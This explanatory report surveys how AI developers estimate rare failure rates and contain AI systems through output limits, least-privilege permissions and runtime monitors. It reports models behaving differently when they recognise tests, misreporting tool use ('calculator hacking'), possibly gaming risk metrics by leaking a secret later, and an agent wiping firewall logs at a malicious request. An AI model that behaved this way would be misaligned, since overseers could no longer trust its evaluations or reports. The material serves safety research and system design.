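It takes many trials without a failure to put an upper limit on the probability of a rare failure, because each trial yields only a pass or a fail. A language model can yield more information than that. It may refuse two requests even though the chance of a harmful answer was one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability of a query. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment. The method assumes that the extreme values follow a regular pattern, which extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate rare floods, gives some reason to expect. If p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among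 n queries, the assumption is that

−log p = C / nᵇ

for some constants C and b, once n is large enough. On suitable axes this is a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test and then extend.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the line works, using two points instead of ten. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth most dangerous 10⁻⁶. Moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. If the pattern continues, every further tenfold increase in queries will reduce it by the same factor. The worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. An evaluator who had seen no harmful answers in testing could therefore still expect some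 after release.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any responses. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

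The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations, and the queries in both came from the same source. The method assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be worst. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined what happens when these assumptions fail. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none like it, and the line will describe only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

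Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and penalised the model for the gap between the forecast from the test and the result in the deployment. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. A gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, so they recommend checking with measurements that were never used in training.

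### Making rare failures common

Several groups have found ways to measure a rare failure directly instead of extrapolating to it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, draw samples from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

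If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in 10 attempts and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence in the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaging these counts over all attempts gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take 10 to 20 times as many samples.

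Later in 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues studied rarer failures in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained altered copies of two small models and estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For certain events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates were still rough. In one set of tests on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average.

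Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that developers had already tried to train away. In their main example, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens, and it fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. Two thousand runs typically contain no failures, which isn't enough to establish the failure rate. They took the change that the extra training had made to the model's word probabilities and applied it in reverse, more and more strongly, until failures became common. At one setting, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They used the probabilities of those failures to work out how quickly the rate falls as the reversal weakens, then extrapolated to the model with no reversal. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. Each estimate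 used about 1,000 labelled runs, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000.

These methods can give too low an estimate if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original, because the sample will usually miss any kind of failure that the original sometimes produces but the unsafe version hardly ever does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure. All of these methods need access to the model's internals or word probabilities, which developers have but outside evaluators often lack.

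A more basic limit is that most of these methods estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time, which leaves the operational profile, p(x) in Zhao's formula, as uncertain as before. This matters because the failure rate can vary enormously with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An estimate within a factor of three for the original wording is of little use to someone who doesn't know how users will phrase the question.

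### Predicting success on each task

Overall failure rates also hide which tasks are risky. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does well on straight roads and badly on winding ones, another does well without fog and badly in it, and two more are affected by both road shape and fog. The last two have no simple pattern. A passenger could use the first car quite safely by avoiding winding roads, but the average doesn't show this.

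The paper's proposal is to build a second model that predicts, before each task, whether the main system will succeed. For a car, the predictor might use the route, the weather and the time of day. For a language model, it might use features of the request and the model's record on similar requests. A data-cleaning team could use these predictions to choose the cheapest model likely to get each case right, and leave a case to people when no model is likely to.

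The tasks on which the predictor forecasts success could be called a validity envelope, the region in which the system's results are likely to be valid. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar "safety envelope", with a rule that rejects any task whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. A developer then has to show only that the system rarely fails on the tasks it accepts, which is a narrower claim and easier to support than showing that it rarely fails across all tasks.

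But the predictor itself needs validation. If it gives each task in a set a 99.9% chance of success, confirming that figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 such tasks without a failure. The predictor also learns from past tasks, so it may assign high confidence to wrong predictions about new kinds of task. A validity envelope is most useful where moderate reliability is enough and a person can handle the rejected cases. It resembles an operating constraint, except that its boundary comes from performance data.

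### Statistical evidence for public uses

A 2026 paper from the Royal Statistical Society recommends that every public-sector AI deployment come with this kind of statistical evidence of performance, reported transparently with its assumptions and limitations. The Society also wants regulators to share a framework that requires measures of uncertainty, separate results for subgroups and tests of robustness. It argues that without these, judgements about AI become subjective and depend on process audits instead of measured risk.

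Its example is live facial recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Society complains that performance claims sometimes omit how testers chose the sample, how uncertain the results are and how error rates differ between demographic groups. The sample size for each group matters a great deal. If a test included 200 people from a minority group and the system misidentified none of them, the true error rate for that group could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if 10,000 members of the group passed the cameras at a station each day, the system would wrongly flag 150 of them.

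This is a good argument for demanding the evidence, but it doesn't show that good evidence is available. The Society itself calls current evaluation of language models fragmented and inadequate, and says benchmarks are often narrow and unrepresentative of real tasks. It wants government to fund better evaluation methods, as Britain did for medical treatments in the 1990s.

### How much a score depends on the test

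ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that the perfect score required a special setup. The model's measured failure rate therefore depended on the setup used.

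The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game and determines what the model can remember. The gap was even larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the older GPT-5.6, whose score tripled when engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

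Error bars describe how much a score would vary with different questions or repeated runs under the same setup. They don't show whether that setup is wrong, and more runs would only have produced a more precise score for the wrong setup.

Supporters of measurement reasonably reply that the failure rate belongs to the model and its harness together, so the evaluator should test the combination that users will get. A standard harness is useful for comparing models on equal terms, but a company that deploys an agent needs results from its own harness. Testing the combination works for ordinary reliability claims, but less well for claims that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, because a user may later find a better harness than the evaluator had. A developer that relied on a low score from GPT-5.6 would have badly underestimated what the same model could do.

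A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models act as their developers intend. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how easy tests are to recognise. GPT-5.2 was given records of its own behaviour, from both tests and real use, and asked to tell them apart. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

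A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that ability, so the researchers also looked for signs of it in the model's written reasoning while it worked. In alignment tests, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Even 1.2% is a serious problem for anyone claiming a failure rate of one in 10,000, because if a model behaves well only in the runs where its reasoning mentions a possible test, its real failure rate could be many times higher.

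### Tests built from real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to solve this problem by building the test from real conversations. Before releasing a new model, they take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous one, with identifying details removed. They delete everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations to check the forecast.

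The simulation was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In the categories of misbehaviour where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, and where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. Across categories, the simulation's forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use.

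The method had less success against a simple baseline, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. The baseline was hard to beat because many categories had rates similar to those of the previous model, GPT-5.2. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in eight. Those categories matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, although 11 is a small sample for judging a method.

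The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and calculate that without these differences the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Until developers remove such differences, an assessor who wanted to allow for a 21-fold error could take a forecast of one in 100,000 as evidence only that the real rate is below about one in 5,000.

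Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated it with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's private data. The forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, even though the conversations were two or three years out of date. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats.

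Agents are difficult to test this way even with private data. An agent may edit files, send requests over a network and make hundreds of other calls to tools, each of which depends on the state of the outside world. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, with access to copies of the original code and records of past responses. They then used another model to pick out the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra information, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

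OpenAI has also built tests for long-running agents from failures observed in its internal use. It reports that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence that the tests are relevant. But these are debugging tests in Zhao's sense, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary work.

Even a perfect simulation would miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. They suggest deliberately oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does for a model's answers. Real conversations would supply the operational profile that the rare-failure methods lack, but only for the kinds of request that people made of the previous model. If a new ability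 changes how people use the model, reweighting old conversations will not reveal the resulting failures.

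## The case for limiting where a system works and what it can do

An AI's failure rate is hard to measure when failures are very rare or when future use is unlike the past. Engineers can sometimes avoid both problems by making sure that every output the AI can produce is safe in the conditions where it works. They can then show that it is safe without knowing its failure rate. Even if the AI were wrong half the time, met unforeseen inputs or behaved differently after an update, the worst result would be poor performance.

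Engineers limit where an AI system works and what it can do by placing operating constraints on its surroundings, inputs or outputs. These constraints help most when the safety claim is strictest. Nobody can run a billion hours of tests on a neural network, but engineers know a great deal about how fences, steel stops and simple electronic circuits fail. A constraint lets them base the safety case on those parts instead of the network.

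### Credit for the AI component

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the choice in terms of assurance "credit", meaning how far the safety argument relies on the AI component behaving well. A developer who takes full credit argues that careful training, testing and internal safeguards have made the AI itself safe enough. A developer who takes no credit assumes that the AI may do anything it is able to do, and relies on the rest of the system to prevent harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the "trustworthiness" and "dependability" ends of a spectrum, and place their own work near the dependability end.

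Suppose that harm occurs only if the AI does something dangerous and a separate protection then fails, and that the developer wants to claim no more than one harmful event in a million demands. If the developer claims nothing about the AI's reliability, it has to assume that the AI does something dangerous on every demand, so the protection may fail only once in a million times. If the developer claims that the AI errs only once in a thousand demands, a protection that fails once in a thousand times is enough. However, the developer needs valid test results to support that claim, and multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the protection is no more likely to fail in the cases that the AI gets wrong than in other cases.

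Engineers faced a similar problem before machine learning, when they used bought-in software in critical systems without being able to see how it had been developed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that their methods closely resemble those developed for such "software of uncertain pedigree". They also complain that people who take credit for AI often fail to assess realistically what harm it could do and how much confidence is needed that it won't. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the safety case into one argument about the AI model and its data and another about the system around it, including backups, monitoring and human control.

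### Three claims about failure

Adelard's report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which reached its final version in March 2026, comes down near the dependability end. It considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in the AI component itself, so the case for using AI in a nuclear plant will mainly concern the wider system. Developers can make three kinds of claim about that system:

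- **Failure can be tolerated.** Even a wrong output will not lead to a hazard.
- **Other components prevent the hazard.** The AI could cause harm, but automatic protection or a human supervisor stops it.
- **The AI removes larger risks.** Some danger remains, but the AI prevents or reduces a greater one.

One system may need all three. Imagine a robot that inspects a radioactive building. If it mislabels a photograph of an undamaged wall, an engineer looks again and no harm follows. If it drives towards a pipe, a bumper switch cuts the power. It may still break down where someone has to fetch it, and the operator accepts this risk because the robot spares workers a weekly trip into the building.

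A developer needs the least knowledge of the AI to claim that its failure can be tolerated, but it is easy to make this claim too quickly. Adelard gives the example of an AI that finds patterns in a plant's logs and has no connection to the safety equipment. It could still cause harm, because an operator reads its diagnoses and may act on them. The developer would have to show that a wrong diagnosis could not lead the operator into a dangerous decision, or that something else would catch the mistake.

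Claiming that the AI removes larger risks than it adds still requires predicting its performance, because someone has to estimate both the risk removed and the risk added. For the inspection robot, this means estimating how often it will get stuck. If it gets stuck every week, the workers receive as much radiation as before, and perhaps more if recovering a robot takes longer than an inspection. Adelard warns that if a failure, or recovering from it, is far more hazardous than the original task, the AI would need to be so reliable that probably nobody could justify using it.

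### A valve with safe limits

Adelard's clearest case of tolerable failure is an AI that adjusts a control within a range where every setting is safe. Suppose an AI controls the valve that lets cooling water into a chemical tank, and its job is to use as little water as possible. The contents become dangerous above 90°C, and below 60°C they thicken and block the outlet. All figures here are invented.

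The engineers first analyse the tank without considering the AI. They calculate that with the valve 40% open, the contents reach 88°C on the hottest day at the highest load the plant is designed for. With the valve 60% open, the contents fall to 62°C on the coldest day at the lowest load. More water always lowers the temperature, so every setting between 40% and 60% keeps the tank within its limits. The engineers only need to check the two ends because they understand how the tank behaves, which they couldn't claim for a neural network.

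They then put a few lines of ordinary software between the AI and the valve:

valve setting = min(60%, max(40%, the AI's request))

The limit leaves an AI command of 55% unchanged, but raises 0% to 40% and lowers 500% to 60%. A metal stop on the valve could do the same job. In the safety case, the engineers now have to show that the calculation about the tank is right, that the limit works and that the AI has no other way to affect the tank. None of these claims depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. The engineers still need a failure rate for the limit, and if they don't rely on the AI for safety, they assume that it will choose the worst possible setting as soon as the limit fails.

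The argument gets harder to make as the number of controls grows. Adelard requires that each setting and every combination of settings be safe. Two valves might each be safe at 60% but drain the shared water supply when both are open that far. If each valve has 21 settings, two valves have 441 combinations and ten have about 17 trillion. Engineers can't test that many one by one, but they can still show that all of them are safe if the physics is simple enough to identify the worst combination.

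An output can also be unsafe because of how quickly it changes. Adelard notes that an AI component can be oversensitive to noise in its inputs, so its output may oscillate even when the true signal is constant. A valve that swings between 40% and 60% every second stays within its permitted range, but it could wear out or send pressure surges through the pipes. The engineers would also need to limit how quickly the setting can change and show that every permitted sequence of settings is safe.

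Unlike a test result, this kind of limit still holds when the AI changes. Adelard thinks that any AI that keeps learning after it enters service will have to be confined to uses where people can tolerate whatever it might come to do. The valve meets that condition, so the supplier could retrain the network every night without affecting the argument about the tank.

### Why a random number generator would also pass

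Adelard points out that the safety argument for the valve would be just as good if a random number generator chose the setting, so bounded outputs do not justify using AI. They can help to show that the risk is tolerable, but the ALARP principle also requires the developer to show that the AI is a better choice than a conventional controller, since an AI that brings no benefit adds unnecessary complexity.

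Evidence of usefulness is much easier to collect. The plant could run the AI and a fixed setting of 50% on alternate days for a few months and compare how much water each uses. A bad day only wastes some water, so the engineers can learn from failures in normal operation, and an error of a few percent in the estimate hardly matters. Statistical methods work well for this comparison, even though it is difficult to use them to support a claim of one failure in a billion. With a constraint in place, the engineers still need to predict performance, but only to answer questions for which ordinary amounts of data are enough.

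Adelard recommends that nuclear engineers develop assurance methods for such "limited control" before attempting full autonomy, where an AI plans long sequences of actions across several connected systems. Unless the assurance of AI components improves significantly, it expects full autonomy to be restricted to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space with nothing it could damage.

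### Limiting the conditions of use

When engineers cannot make every output safe, they can still limit the situations the AI has to handle. An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather and speed. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that driving is easier on motorways or in traffic jams than on city streets. A developer might seek assurance for motorways alone and have the car hand over control or stop when it leaves them. This removes hazards such as children running out between parked cars and narrows the operational profile to be tested.

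An operational design domain provides weaker protection than a limit on outputs, because a car restricted to motorways can still make a fatal mistake there. It also works only if there is a way to detect when the car has left the permitted conditions. Checking a speed or a location is fairly easy. But if an object detector works only in good light, deciding whether a particular image is clear enough may be beyond current technology, according to Adelard. A second neural network trained to do this would need assurance of its own. A developer may have to choose a smaller domain with a boundary that simple instruments can check, such as "between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., with the light meter above a set value".

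A single safety rule for a wide domain has to allow for the worst conditions anywhere in it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, worked out how much this can cost. They studied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye used in their test cars. One rule sets the distance that a car must keep from the one in front so that it can always stop in time. When both cars are travelling at speed v, the distance is

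d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − v²/2B

Here ρ is the delay before the rear car brakes, a is its acceleration during that delay, b is the weakest braking it might manage and B is the strongest braking the front car might manage. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Koopman and his co-authors used a speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 0.3g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a good road, the rear car might reliably brake at 0.6g, while the front car could brake at up to 1g. The formula then gives 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9, or about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05g, it needs 695 metres. If the front car might also brake harder than 1g, the distance rises to 727 metres.

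A car that always kept 727 metres back would be very safe from this kind of collision but almost useless. At that distance, a lane of five-metre cars could carry about 120 an hour, compared with nearly 2,000 at 40 metres. Other drivers would also keep pulling into the gap.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many narrower "micro-ODDs", each with its own limit. One might cover dry, flat, divided highways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover steep hills with ice. Engineers prove that the car is safe in the worst case within each micro-ODD, and the car switches between them as conditions change. The car needs the 700-metre gap only when there may be ice. Developers can start with cautious rules, perhaps keeping below 20 km/h in most conditions, and add faster micro-ODDs as they finish work on each. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt the idea by giving each micro-ODD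 its own emergency backup.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere. Each proof holds only if the car has chosen the right micro-ODD, and a car that mistakes ice for dry road will leave a gap of 40 metres when it needs nearly 700. They answer that it helps to separate the proof for each micro-ODD from the probability that the car has chosen the right one. The car can also choose cautiously, for example by assuming in freezing weather after rain that there are patches of ice before it has detected any.

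This is an improvement, but estimating the probability of a wrong choice still means predicting performance, and the paper leaves the mathematics of switching to future work. Micro-ODDs work best where the car can detect the boundary from reliable information such as a map, a thermometer reading or its own speed.

A proof can also miss cases. Koopman and colleagues found that the original distance formula compared only where the two cars would come to rest. If the rear car had better brakes, the formula could allow a gap at which it would hit the front car partway through braking, because its calculated stopping point was still behind the front car's. They added a term for this case. They also describe an icy valley where the front car slides through the bottom, up the far side and back down into the car behind. A large gap would not prevent that collision, because the rule assumes that the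 front car never moves backwards.

### Separating the system and changing its surroundings

If a physical barrier prevents a condition from arising, the system doesn't have to recognise it. The Docklands Light Railway in London, for example, has long run without drivers. *The Safety of Autonomy* attributes the success of such railways to their controlled environments, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the movement of trains. Since there should be no pedestrians on the tracks, the train doesn't have to tell a pedestrian from a shadow.

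Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for such opportunities while a project is still an idea. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares the road needs a sophisticated AI to recognise other vehicles and people. On an isolated track it doesn't, and engineers can assure the whole system by ordinary methods. Their other examples use virtual boundaries. An AI might fly an unmanned aircraft without restriction inside a block of empty airspace, while a conventional navigation system monitors the aircraft's position and takes over if it reaches the edge. This "geofence" costs much less than a wall, but it depends on the navigation system working and on nobody else entering the airspace.

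Smaller changes can also help. Adelard suggests installing extra lights, and a monitor to check them, so that the camera always gets images like those in the AI's training data. The lights keep the AI out of untested conditions, though they don't make it more capable.

Separation limits a system to routes that somebody has prepared for it. A shuttle on its own track needs land and construction, and it can't take a passenger to an address on another street. People who want driverless cars mostly want them for ordinary roads, where separation is least available.

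### Limits on software agents

A software agent can delete records, send money or publish private data. Companies can limit these actions with methods they already use for staff and ordinary programs. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote the main guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

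One of their scenarios shows why permissions matter more than instructions. A company uses an agent to install security updates and lets it write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. Better training might make the agent refuse, but its developers would have to estimate how often it would refuse across every possible wording of the request. If the agent can write only to the folders that updates use, it cannot delete the logs, however persuasive the request is.

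The principle of least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners combine it with other limits. Agents work in isolated environments, so that a fault in one cannot spread easily, and they have no permission to alter the logs of their own actions. They can use only approved versions of approved tools. High-stakes actions need a person's approval. Systems should also check permissions at every request, because an agent whose permissions are checked only at startup may keep access it should have lost.

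*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes some newer tools for limiting what an agent can do. One, Progent, uses a language model to draft rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Ordinary software then checks each action against the rules. If the language model proposes a change to the rules, a logic program checks whether it would give the agent more power. If so, the change needs approval. Another tool, AC4A, can restrict an agent to particular parts of a web page.

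Even when each action needs a user's approval, an agent may act twice on one approval. Suppose a user approves one payment and the agent crashes just after making it. When the agent restarts, it may request a new single-use authorisation and pay again. To prevent this, the system that issues authorisations must keep a permanent count of how often the agent has used each approval.

Permissions that may be reasonable separately can also be harmful together. An agent that can both read customer records and send email, for example, can email the records to a stranger. The agencies warn that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated. An agent has far more possible sequences than a set of valves, and simple physics can't be used to identify the worst one. Separating the two permissions prevents the agent from emailing out records, but it also stops the agent from answering a customer's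 question about an order by email.

Permissions control what an agent can do much better than what it can say. A rule can ensure that a medical assistant writes only to its own patients, but not that its advice is correct. Limiting the assistant's function can still remove some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system for medical advice has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can block such requests. The hazard of wrong medical advice remains, because giving advice is the assistant's job. It is rarely possible to claim that every output is safe when people will rely on the text.

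### Ranking the limits by strength and cost

People in AI often call all of these measures "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a study of the term, suggests the term may be too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Safety engineers have long ranked protections in a "hierarchy of controls", which puts measures that remove a hazard above measures that depend on people behaving correctly. To protect a building from fire, they first try to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. If they can't, they install sprinklers and consider what happens if the sprinklers fail.

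The same ranking can be applied to AI, as in these examples:

| Control, from strongest to weakest | Example | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Stop doing a low-value task instead of giving it to an agent | Whatever the task or the AI would have provided |
| Substitute something less dangerous | Replace one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones | Each carries less, and one shared fault could affect them all |
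| Build in a barrier | Valve limits, isolated tracks, narrow permissions | Any good action that lies beyond the barrier |
| Rely on rules and people | Approval before an irreversible action | Staff time and delay |
| Protect whatever is exposed | Protective clothing near a robot, or backups of files that an agent can edit | The failure still happens, and somebody has to repair the damage |

The strongest controls tend to give up the most usefulness. Keeping an agent out of a company's accounts prevents it from losing money, but also from paying bills. Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions keeps more of the benefit. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task and each check takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 100 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. If only three of the actions are irreversible, checking just those takes 90 seconds. A&O Shearman's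 *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary, reports the agencies' view that until standards mature, organisations should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency gains.

More precise limits on permissions can sometimes improve both safety and usefulness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which the system tracked which part of the user's instructions each permission came from. When the user changed one part, the system withdrew only the permissions that depended on it. The agents acted more safely and completed more of their tasks. The experiment covered only three language models and two tasks, but the result makes sense, because a system without this tracking must either cancel every permission or leave outdated ones in place.

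Adelard sees a recurring tension between making an AI system easy to assure and making it useful. The most cautious developer could restrict an AI to inputs it has already been tested on, but people use AI largely because it can handle new ones. The greatest benefits are likely to come from tasks that neither people nor ordinary software can do, and those are also the hardest to check.

How much a limit reduces a system's usefulness depends largely on whether a simple mechanism can detect when an action is safe. On a cool day, the AI that controls the tank could save water by closing the valve to 35%, but the limit forbids this because it would be dangerous on a hot day. The engineers can recover most of the saving by adding a thermometer and allowing a lower minimum opening in cool weather. Braking in a car is much harder to limit in this way. Full braking may save a pedestrian or cause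 a rear-end crash, and Koopman and colleagues point out that a strict cap on braking would lead to more collisions of other kinds. The right amount of braking depends on what is on the road, and a driverless car in ordinary traffic usually needs another AI to determine that.

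## The case for runtime monitors and safe fallbacks

A fixed limit has to suit every situation a system may meet, so it usually forbids some actions that would be safe and useful. Engineers can avoid this by letting the AI issue any command after which a simpler controller could still keep the system safe. A driverless car could then go fast on an empty road and would have to slow down only near an obstacle.

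This design also needs a runtime monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks the system during operation and triggers a response when the system nears or breaks a limit. The fallback is the simpler controller, safe state or person that then takes over. The safety case rests mainly on these two components, so it depends little on how well the AI performs. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that safety then gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification each time they change that controller.

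### How the Simplex architecture works

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed before the rise of modern neural networks. Its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers safely on critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a fallback controller simple enough to trust, and a monitor with a rule for switching between them. The following steps repeat many times a second:

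1. Sensors measure the system's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes control.

The switching rule depends on knowing the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call these the recoverable region. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the system is in state s and receives command a, and β(s) for the command that the fallback gives in state s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

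- R contains no unsafe states.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The second condition means that the fallback never leaves the region once it starts inside it. Since the region contains no unsafe states, the fallback can run indefinitely without an accident. The monitor should allow a command a only if f(s, a) is in R.

A state can be outside the recoverable region before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that waited for a collision, or even for a dangerously small gap, would intervene too late.

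### Why the switch has to come early

Suppose that a car's fallback brakes in a straight line. If the car is travelling at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay t, and they then slow the car at a rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop. At 20 m/s it needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The recoverable region is every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is longer than the stopping distance. A car 30 metres from a parked lorry is inside the region at 10 m/s and outside it at 20 m/s.

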